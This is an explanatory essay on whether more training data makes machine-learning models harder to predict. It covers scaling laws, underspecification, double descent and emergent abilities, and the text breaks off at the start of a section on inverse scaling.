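# Does more training data make learned models less predictable, and why does it matter how they reach their answers?

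## Learned models and what it means to predict them

Machine learning produces a program's behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. The resulting program is called a learned model, and its behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that an automatic procedure adjusts while it works through the examples. Image classifiers, chatbots and much of the software in self-driving cars are learned models. A common claim is that the more data a model learns from, the harder its behaviour is to predict, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to check how it reaches its solutions as well as the solutions themselves.

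Parts of the claim may well be right, but it combines several questions. "Harder to foresee" can mean at least four things, and "how it reaches its solutions" can mean three. Evidence for one reading often doesn't support another. Other things also usually change along with the amount of data.

### How training produces a rule

Suppose a program estimates how many minutes a parcel delivery will take by multiplying its only input, the distance in kilometres, by its only parameter, a number w. At first w is 1, and the one training example is a 2 km delivery that took 6 minutes. The program estimates 2 minutes, which is 4 too few. A loss function converts this error into a number that training is meant to reduce. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is 16.

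The training procedure then calculates how the loss changes as w changes. At w = 1 the slope is −16, so a slightly larger w gives a smaller loss. The procedure therefore raises w by 16 times a small number called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.05, w goes up by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8, the estimate becomes 3.6 minutes and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

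The program now has the rule "three minutes per kilometre". The programmer chose the form of the rule, the loss, the learning rate and the example, but the program calculated the 3 from them.

Neural networks, which chain together many simple units through adjustable connections, learn by the same kind of step. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) write this step as new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight, where a weight is a parameter on a connection. But in a network, the slope for one weight depends on the current values of the others, and adjusting that weight changes their slopes. A person can read off w in the one-parameter program and know exactly what the program will do, but they would learn almost nothing about what GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, will do from reading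 off one of its 175 billion parameters.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very broad body of writing, and the loss measures how badly it does this. Post-training then uses chosen examples or rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players who found the right inputs could still get the fine-tuned model to discuss any topic, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) recount in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*.

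Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so researchers can change only the seed and see how much the result depends on chance. They can also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, partway through training and later test what the model could do at each stage.

### What there is to predict

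The easiest thing to forecast about a model is its average loss. Ganguli and colleagues describe how this loss falls as developers increase model size, data and computation together. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. If predicting a model only meant predicting its average loss, the claim that more data makes models less predictable would already look doubtful.

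But people use a model for particular tasks, and its score on one task can behave quite differently from its average loss. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is much harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so performance on it can jump while the overall loss falls smoothly.

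Knowing a model's score on a task isn't enough to predict what it will do with a particular input. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) imagine six self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who knows the road or the weather can tell fairly well whether to get in. For two more systems, the passenger needs to know both, and for the last two, even knowing both isn't enough for a simple forecast.

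They turn this into a definition. Let v be the outcome that matters, say 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for a failure, and let p be a forecaster's probability of success before the journey. The forecaster pays a penalty S(p, v) for being off. The unpredictability of the system is then the lowest average penalty that any forecaster in some chosen family can reach:

Q = min E[S(p, v)]

Here E is the average over inputs, systems and users, and the minimum is over the forecasters in the family. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If a system succeeds on 70% of journeys and nothing in advance distinguishes those that will succeed from those that will fail, the best forecast for each journey is 0.7, and the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the system fails exactly when there is fog, a forecaster who can see the fog can achieve a penalty of zero.

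A claim that a model has become harder to predict is incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting and what they have to work with. A model could become harder to predict for a person who knows two facts about the road and, at the same time, easier for someone with a year of driving records and a second learned model to analyse them.

Predictability also depends on how detailed the forecast has to be. A passenger needs to know whether the car will arrive safely, not every point where it will brake. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) similarly notes that when narrow systems outperformed people, observers could foresee that the system would win but not what actions it would take. For a chatbot, whether a reply will be correct or harmful is usually a better target for prediction than its exact wording.

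All of this assumes that the inputs a model meets in use resemble those it was trained and tested on. Distribution shift is when they differ from either set. If the delivery program learned "three minutes per kilometre" from city streets, it will estimate two hours for a 40 km motorway trip, which is far too long. The program is still applying the same rule correctly, but testing it on more city deliveries would never have exposed the problem. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) stresses that this sort of problem also affects "frozen" systems, which no longer learn after release. One source is data that don't represent the problem well enough, which can make the learned function give wild values. Another is overfitting, where the function matches its training examples closely but generalises badly.

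The timing of the forecast matters too. Before training there is no model to examine, so a developer has to extrapolate from smaller or earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to predict its next language model's benchmark scores from the planned computation, text and parameter count, because the training run is so expensive. After training, the developer can run tests, examine the model's internals, and try inputs to see what it does with them. Trying an input nearly settles how the model will respond to it (many systems add some randomness to their outputs), but nobody can try every input in advance, so a forecast after training is still a guess about the untried ones. Forecasts can therefore be poor before training and good afterwards, and someone who only wants to use the finished model may not care about the earlier ones.

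### Opacity and unpredictability

A system is opaque when people can't tell why it does what it does, and unpredictable when they can't tell what it will do. People often go from calling a system opaque to calling it unpredictable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), for example, classes neural networks as opaque both in practice and in principle, and gives unpredictability for users as one possible result. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that the opacity applies to experts as well.

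Opacity can make a system harder to predict, but opacity and unpredictability are separate problems. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes the requirement that AI do what people expect from the requirement that it do so for intelligible reasons. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the two problems also have different effects: unpredictability makes a system hard to verify because testers can't cover every condition, while a lack of explanation makes failures harder to diagnose.

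A system can be predictable even if nobody knows how it works inside. Zhou and colleagues consider a language model that sorts consumer complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one. The model is useless but perfectly predictable in their sense, because anyone can say in advance that it will send the next complaint to the wrong department. The passenger who checks the weather before getting into the car can likewise predict how it will perform without knowing how it works, though the car is more useful than the complaint sorter.

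Conversely, a rule can be fully readable and still hard to forecast. A standard example, which Stein and Raidl use, is the logistic map, a one-line formula from population biology. Start with a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply by 4, and repeat with the result. After ten rounds, a start of 0.51 gives about 0.530, while a start of 0.52 gives about 0.996. Anyone who knows the exact starting number can compute the answer, but someone who knows only that it was "about a half" can say very little about the result after ten rounds.

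This weakens the original claim's inference from "hard to foresee" to "so one must watch how it works". Looking inside the model might improve a forecast or be worth doing for other reasons, such as finding out what went wrong, but neither follows just from the model being hard to predict.

### Three meanings of "how it reached a solution"

Suppose someone asks a language model for 17 × 24, and it answers 408 and shows its working: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. How did the model reach that answer?

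One answer is the training history, meaning the data, rewards and successive checkpoints through which the model learned to multiply. Another is the internal computation, the sequence of calculations inside the model that turned this question into this answer. A third is the written reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is the text the model produced before answering 408.

A model's written working can differ from the computation that produced its answer. Here the working is valid arithmetic, but that alone doesn't show that the internal computation followed those steps. The model could have memorized the answer from a multiplication table in its training text. Zhou and colleagues warn that language models can simply mimic human-like explanations through chain of thought. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) also list the possibility of misleading written reasoning among the many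 open problems in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*.

Stein and Raidl similarly distinguish the training history from the finished model. They use "prediction opacity" for not knowing which real-world patterns the finished network encodes, and "learning opacity" for not understanding how its weights developed during training. Keeping better logs won't remove learning opacity, even if the records are complete. A researcher with the learning algorithm, settings, data and source code has a fully accurate description of the training process, but will still find it very hard to anticipate, even roughly, how a given way of choosing the starting weights will affect the run.

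Which meaning matters depends on what a person wants to know. If a model's answers got worse after an update, the training history is the natural place to look. If a doctor doubts one particular diagnosis, the internal computation behind it is more relevant, and the written reasoning helps only as far as it reflects that computation. Anwar and colleagues' definition of assurance covers all of these, since it includes any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned (trying to do what its developer intends). Examples are behavioural tests, explanations of internal processing, and responsible practice by the developer.

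### Why the effect of data is hard to isolate

The claim is about data, but models trained on more data usually differ in other ways too. Ganguli and colleagues compare model size, dataset size and training duration to ingredients in a chemical reaction: the loss keeps improving if developers increase all three in tandem, and too little of any one limits the gains. Developers therefore have good reason to increase them together, so a large new model typically has more parameters and more computation behind it than a small old one, as well as more text. When Ganguli and colleagues remark that larger models tend to be harder to characterise than smaller ones, they are comparing models that typically differ in all these ways.

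Separating the effect of more data from the effects of model size, computation and content takes deliberate experiments. Researchers can keep the model size fixed and vary the amount of data, but one pass over twice as much text also takes about twice the computation. To keep computation fixed as well, they can compare one pass over a large set of examples with several passes over a small set. The extra text in the larger set must also come from the same sources as the rest. Otherwise the content changes along with the amount, and any change in behaviour could come from either.

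## What theory says more data can and cannot settle

"More data" can mean more examples to train a model on or more examples to test it on. The clearest guarantees in statistics concern testing, so this section starts with a finished model and a set of examples that were not used to build it.

### What a large test set guarantees

Suppose a model sorts parcels into "fragile" and "ordinary", and gets some fixed but unknown share of all possible parcels wrong. Nobody can measure this true error directly, because that would mean checking every parcel. But anyone can check n parcels and count the mistakes. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how misleading such a count can be. For examples that count simply as right or wrong, the general version in Binghamton University's *Concentration Inequalities*, a set of course notes, becomes

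P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Here P is a probability and ε is the gap that would worry us. With n = 10,000 test parcels and ε = 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the right-hand side is about 0.0007, so a test of this size has less than a one in a thousand chance of being off by more than two percentage points. With only 1,000 parcels, the same formula gives 0.90, which guarantees very little. Estimating the error twice as precisely takes four times as many examples, according to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning.

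The formula contains nothing about the model's parameters, training data or internal workings, so it applies both to GPT-3 and to a program with one parameter.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The test examples must be independent of each other, so 10,000 frames from one video don't count as 10,000 examples. They must come from the same distribution as the inputs the guarantee covers, so a test on city deliveries guarantees nothing about motorways. They also must not have been used to choose the model, which includes training it, because a program that merely stores its training examples will score perfectly on them and then guess on everything else.

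This last assumption fails more often than one might expect. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 scores is off by more than two points could be as high as 1,000 × 0.0007, or about 0.7. Doubling the test set lowers this limit to about 0.0002, so more data helps a lot. But the calculation holds only if the developer settles on all 1,000 models before seeing any results. If one model's score influences the design of the next, the test set is no longer fresh. The textbook calls this adaptive overfitting and says that worst-case theory may overstate the harm it does in practice.

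Training is a far more extreme case of choosing a model on the examples. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. Applied to all of them, the same argument requires about 14 trillion training examples to guarantee that the training error is within two percentage points of the true error. Learning theorists have subtler ways to measure how flexible a class of models is. According to the textbook, these also tend to require absurd numbers of examples for deep networks, which in practice often generalise well from thousands. The theory therefore can't guarantee in advance that a large network will work on new inputs, though it doesn't predict failure either.

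### When the data fit more than one rule

You can know a model's error rate without knowing what rule it uses. Suppose every fragile parcel in the sorter's records has both a red label and a padded box, and every ordinary parcel has neither. A program that sorts only by label makes no mistakes on these records, and neither does one that sorts only by box. Ten billion more records of the same kind can't show which rule the sorter has learned, because both rules give the same answer every time. They give different answers when the warehouse runs out of padded boxes and a parcel with a red label arrives in a plain one.

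A little algebra shows what settles the matter instead. Let the sorter calculate

score = a × label + b × box

where "label" and "box" are 1 if the parcel has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let it call a parcel fragile when the score is above 0.5. Every fragile parcel in the records has both features, so its score is a + b, and training pushes that sum towards 1. Nothing in the records affects how the 1 divides between a and b. The slope of the loss is the same for both, so each training step changes them by the same amount. If a starts at 0.8 and b at 0, training ends near a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and the labelled parcel in the plain box gets a score of 0.9. If the starting values are the other way round, it gets 0.1 and the sorter treats it as ordinary. The two sorters saw identical data, and only the random starting point separates them.

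D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models with similar error on new examples from the training distribution. They looked for the problem in real systems by repeating training runs, and one of their simplest illustrations is a simulated epidemic.

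In that simulation, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is how long they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.5 per day with D = 4 days and β = 0.3 per day with D = 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. But under the standard equations, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 53% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs that fit the early data identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The pair their fitting procedure returned depended on its starting guess for D.

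Data from later in the epidemic would fix this, since the two curves eventually separate, but counting early cases every hour instead of every day would not. A different kind of evidence would also fix it. D'Amour and colleagues note that in practice epidemiologists estimate D from studies of patients and β from studies of social contact.

The same goes for parcels. Suppose 1 parcel in 1,000 has a label but no padded box. A set of 1,000 parcels then contains one such case on average, and the probability that it contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A set of a million contains about 1,000. The larger set is much better for telling the two rules apart, but only because of those 1,000 parcels. Collecting just 1,000 mismatched parcels would be equally useful for this question. A million parcels from a warehouse that never runs out of padded boxes would not help.

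Average error barely reflects any of this. Even when mismatches occur once in 1,000 cases, a sorter that relies on the box is wrong only 0.1% of the time, far inside the two-point margin of the earlier test.

Underspecification gives little support to the idea that data itself makes models less predictable. If the examples contain no errors and the list of possible rules stays fixed, adding examples can shrink the set of rules that fit them all but never enlarge it. A bigger model can enlarge that set because it can represent more rules. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a model with more parameters than data points is inherently underspecified.

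Data can also favour the wrong rule over the right one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. Adding more images of that kind would only strengthen the evidence that ink is a useful clue. But this failure is easier to foresee than the sorter's, because models trained in the same way should all share it, whereas with underspecification they can fail differently.

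### Many good models

Statisticians knew about this long before modern language models. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories about what happened.

Breiman's main example is a linear equation that may use only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the best one. He shows three such equations that rely on largely different variables, so each implies that different variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with different starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. With decision trees, which classify using a series of questions,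 removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree that was almost exactly as accurate.

Some of this variety would disappear with more data. If one equation has a true error of 5% and another 5.5%, a test on 1,000 examples can't reliably tell them apart, but a test on a million examples measures each error to within about 0.2 percentage points. But more data can't separate equations whose true errors are equal. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that if many models are equally good, scientists can't determine which one generated the data.

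That is a serious problem for someone who wants an explanation, but less so for someone who only wants a forecast, because two equations can use different variables and still give nearly the same answers. Breiman also found that combining many competing models, such as by having 100 trees vote, reduces the instability and often improves accuracy. However, nobody can easily follow how the vote came about.

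The differences matter when inputs change. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and only the second layer is trained. They let the number of examples and the number of units grow without limit, in a fixed ratio. Two such networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable error on the training distribution, yet their predictions differ nearly as much as that error allows. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to hurt one network, can triple its error while hardly affecting the other. Because the shift was chosen to do harm, we can learn little from this result about how often ordinary changes would have the same effect. But it shows that even with unlimited data, low average error doesn't determine how a model responds to a shift.

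### Language models and infinite data

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language models don't escape the problem by training on so much text. They start by noting that loss depends only on text that occurs. If a prompt never occurs, a model can continue it in any way without affecting its loss, however much data there is.

They demonstrate this with a toy language in which every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". Two rules describe the language: the number of a's equals the number of b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, so it never occurs in the training data. A model could still follow the matching rule by adding "bb", or it could continue the string another way.

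Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on this toy language. It followed the matching rule on 43.7% of unseen prompts of this sort, averaged over 20 seeds. They then trained two more models, adding a loss term that encouraged the matching rule on such prompts in one model and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at widely different rates.

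In real text, it's hard to say that any prompt has a probability of exactly zero, so Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for prompts that are merely very rare. It concerns in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They start with a simplified mathematical model of text and construct a second model that is as close to it as one likes on average but gives the wrong answer on certain long prompts full of examples. The two models differ only in the probabilities they assign after those prompts, which are so rare that the average hardly changes.

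These proofs show that such models exist, but not that training will find them. After training, the plain transformer followed the matching rule far more often than before, when its success rate was zero, even though the loss didn't reward it for doing so on unseen prompts. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, which are preferences for some rules over others that come from the network's design and the training procedure. Such biases can also make the result of training predictable. If training always starts the parcel sorter with a and b both at zero, both will always end at 0.5, so anyone who knows the procedure can predict how the weight will be divided, even though the data don't settle it.

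Two models that respond identically to every input can still have different parameters, and further training may then make them respond differently. Reizinger and colleagues cite work in which models with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. Testing the original models, on any amount of data, wouldn't have shown which was better to fine-tune.

### When more training data makes a model worse

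In all these cases, extra training data is at worst useless. In other cases it does harm, and the simple example of a straight line shows how.

Suppose the correct answer is always 1, whatever the input x, and a program predicts a + b × x. Its only example is x = 1 with answer 1. Many lines pass through that point. Training that starts with a and b at zero ends with both at 0.5, so the program predicts 2 when x is 3. Now add an example at x = 1.1, where a measurement error makes the answer 1.2. Only one line passes through both points, and it predicts 5 when x is 3, so doubling the data raises the program's error there from 1 to 4. Another hundred examples, spread over a wide range of x, would solve the problem. No line could pass through all of them, so the measurement errors would largely cancel out.

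A model is most at risk of predicting poorly on new examples when it has only just enough flexibility to fit all its training examples, including errors in the data. This also explains double descent, in which a model's error on new examples can fall as researchers make it larger, rise to a peak near that point, and then fall again. Beyond the peak, many parameter settings fit the data, and training tends to find one that fits the errors without making other predictions much worse.

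Adding data moves the peak in test error, because fitting more examples takes a larger model. A model that was past the peak can therefore end up at it. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reports this in small models that translate German into English. Training on 18,000 samples instead of 4,000 generally improved results, but it made test loss worse for some model sizes. Quadrupling the data did not improve image classifiers near the peak, though it did improve clearly smaller and clearly larger ones.

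These results come from a narrow setting. Nakkiran and colleagues trained the models for a long time instead of stopping when performance on new examples was best. The peaks were strongest when they deliberately mislabelled some training images, although some peaks appeared without this. When they stopped training when performance was best, they found no case in which more data hurt, but they knew of no reason why it couldn't happen. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work, likewise says the effect appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularization (methods that discourage overly complicated solutions, such as by penalising large parameters).

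Later theory has made the effect look less strange. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows it in ordinary linear models by fixing the number of input variables and varying the number of examples. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) shows that well-tuned regularization can reduce it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back at least three decades before its modern revival and argues that existing mathematical tools can explain it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, possibly because of common practices such as early stopping.

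Double descent is therefore weak evidence that more data makes models less predictable. It concerns accuracy, and a model's accuracy can fall in a foreseeable way. Nakkiran and colleagues come closest to supporting the claim when they warn that near the critical point, small changes to a model or its training may have unexpected effects. They can roughly locate that point but don't fully understand how wide the affected region around it is.

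### What this implies for each kind of forecast

Once a model has been trained, a larger test set gives a more precise estimate of its average loss, as long as the loss on a single example can't exceed some limit. Before training, theoretical guarantees about average loss are too loose to be useful, so developers rely on scaling laws, which could in principle stop working.

After training, a score on one task is as easy to measure as the average loss, given enough fresh examples of that task. But the theory doesn't let us work out that score from the average loss, because a single task, such as the three-digit addition that GPT-3 learned, contributes so little to the average.

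More data should usually make a model's answers to particular inputs easier to forecast, at least where each input has one correct answer. Whenever two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so two models that each make mistakes on 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4% of them, even if they work in completely different ways. On Zhou and colleagues' measure of unpredictability, a system whose failures look random to the forecaster gets an average squared penalty of 0.09 at an error rate of 10% and about 0.02 at 2%. If more data lowers the error rate, it lowers this penalty too, but the forecaster still won't know which inputs the system will get wrong.

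Distribution shift removes this protection, because error rates on the old inputs don't limit how often models disagree on the new ones. The sorter that uses the label and the sorter that uses the box agree on every parcel in the records but disagree on every labelled parcel in a plain box. More data makes behaviour on such parcels easier to predict if it includes some of them. Otherwise, predicting that behaviour requires experiments to find out which rule the training procedure tends to favour.

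## Comparing models of different sizes

Theory doesn't settle how well a developer can predict what a large model will do before training it. Researchers study this by training models of increasing size and checking whether the small models' results would have predicted those of the large ones. Average loss is mostly predictable in this way. Particular skills are much less predictable, though some of the best-known surprises depend partly on how people score the answers.

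### A formula for average loss

A developer with a fixed computing budget can spend it on a larger model or on more text. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They described the final loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model trains on. E is the loss that even an ideal model trained on unlimited text would have, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set the size of these extra losses, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

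The constants come from fitting the formula to the results of the training runs, and the first published values fitted them poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the results off a published graph and repeated the fit. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

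L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Doubling the text to 2.8 trillion tokens divides the last term by 2^0.3658, or about 1.29, which reduces the term to 0.0583 and the loss to 1.9570. This is a small gain, raising the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) from 13.9% to 14.1%. Another doubling would lower the loss by 0.013, compared with 0.017 for the first. More data therefore lowers average loss in a regular way that a developer can estimate in advance.

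In this formula, "more data" means new, unrepeated text from the same mix of sources. Training on twice as much text also takes about twice the computation, so the example doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more computation.

The forecast is also less exact than its four decimal places suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues give B a standard error of about 1,293, more than half of B's value. With the original constants, the same doubling would lower the loss by 0.025, about 50% more than with the corrected ones. The original fit went wrong partly because the fitting program stopped too early, as the team that produced it later confirmed.

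Hoffmann and colleagues' main practical advice is to increase parameters and text in equal proportion, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula is consistent with that ratio, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds up under various changes to the analysis. The advice applies only to getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run deliberately train it on far more text, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

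Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their forecast outside the range of their experiments. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers predicted that the same computation would produce a better model if it were four times smaller and trained on four times as much text. The corrected constants also give the smaller model a lower loss, about 1.97 compared with 2.00 for Gopher. They then built the smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), OpenAI later forecast one overall measure of GPT-4's performance from models that together used about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 did.

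But scaling laws can mislead. According to an influential one from 2020, developers with ten times the computation should make models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time had trained on far too little text. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that how researchers train models, evaluate them and fit curves can significantly change their conclusions.

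### Smooth loss and sudden skills

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues contrasted this regularity with sudden gains in particular skills. Their best-known example was GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which jumped from under 1% to 80%. Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would give 25%, but the full model scored 60%. For a Google model that writes programs, the share of programs that solved the problem hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

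These systems are old now, but the examples shaped how people talk about prediction. Ganguli and colleagues argued that smooth loss curves encourage companies to build larger models, while the irregular skills make the consequences hard to anticipate. Bowman compared training a larger model to buying a "mystery box" because the lab can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but not of which ones.

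He also describes a different kind of surprise, in which researchers find an ability they hadn't known to test for. They apparently discovered only after training GPT-3 how well it could learn practical tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Several months after its wide release, they discovered that it could do better on hard problems by writing out its reasoning. Such surprises can happen even without a sudden jump in performance as models grow.

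Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples, including Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google then built PaLM without the changes they had suggested, and at 540 billion parameters it scored above chance. The earlier results had misled people about both why GPT-3 failed and whether larger models would succeed.

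In these graphs, Wei and colleagues plot skills against training computation and number of parameters. They don't plot them against the amount of data, because many model families, including GPT-3's, use the same number of training examples at every size. More data therefore didn't cause the jump in GPT-3's ability to add.

More data can still change the model size at which a skill appears. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5% on MMLU, while Gopher, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same amount of computation. A developer who looked only at parameter counts would have expected Chinchilla to do worse.

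### Does the scoring create the jump?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a whole ten-token answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number of correct tokens | Chance that all ten are right (p^10) |
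|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model improves a lot, but its score for complete answers rises by only 11 points. The score then rises by 79 points as p goes from 0.8 to 0.99. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with p = 0.5 gets only about one answer in a thousand completely right and will probably score zero on 100 questions.

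Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on models from the GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong tokens, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives one point or none for each multiple-choice question. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under the multiple-choice rule, but these disappeared when the researchers scored the models' probabilities on the same tasks with a squared penalty.

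Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but they found that the approximation still matched the general shape of the published results. A more serious objection is that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, using both the probability on the correct option and the squared penalty. Under either measure, performance improved only after pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability of the correct answers rose with scale even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they said this didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

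So the scoring explanation probably accounts for many of the jumps, but not all of them. Under that explanation, a sharp rise can still be predictable, because a developer who can extrapolate p from smaller models can calculate p^10 before training the larger one. But the calculation magnifies errors in p. If the forecast for p is 0.95, give or take 0.02, the predicted accuracy on complete answers ranges from 48% to 74%.

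The all-or-nothing score still matters when improvement is gradual, because a sum with one wrong digit is of little use to the person who asked for it. Partial credit is a good way to anticipate a new skill, but anyone relying on the model also needs to know how often it will get the whole answer right.

### How many tasks follow a smooth trend?

The famous examples could be rare exceptions, so a count across many tasks is more informative. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study published the year before. After they applied a simple mathematical transformation to the loss, scores rose in a nearly straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

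Lourie and colleagues also found that a comparison between training corpora (bodies of text) can depend on which text is used to measure loss, a seemingly minor choice. To compare models trained on different corpora, researchers measure their loss on the same separate text, called validation data, and ask which corpus gives the better task score at a given loss. For a test of answering questions in a conversation, a corpus called RedPajama looked better than one called C4 when the validation data were ordinary web text, but worse when they were computer code. The models and their conversation scores were the same both times. Only the measured losses differed, and a model can be bad at predicting code without being bad at conversation.

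Small differences between studies can also affect whether a trend appears. On one test of common-sense questions, scores changed direction in one project but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. A test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second project, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to the models covering too narrow a range of losses. A trend did appear in the first project, which covered a wider range.

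That last case is a good reason not to treat 39% as a fixed rate. Some tasks may look irregular only because the models in the study were too similar. Lourie and colleagues used existing data from two projects, which could share unknown biases, and they say their result describes current practice. They compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, when training was notoriously difficult until researchers learned to do it reliably. Still, given the count, a developer can't assume that a new task will follow a smooth trend.

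### When larger models do worse

The tasks on which larger models score worse are examples of inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find more of them. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11.

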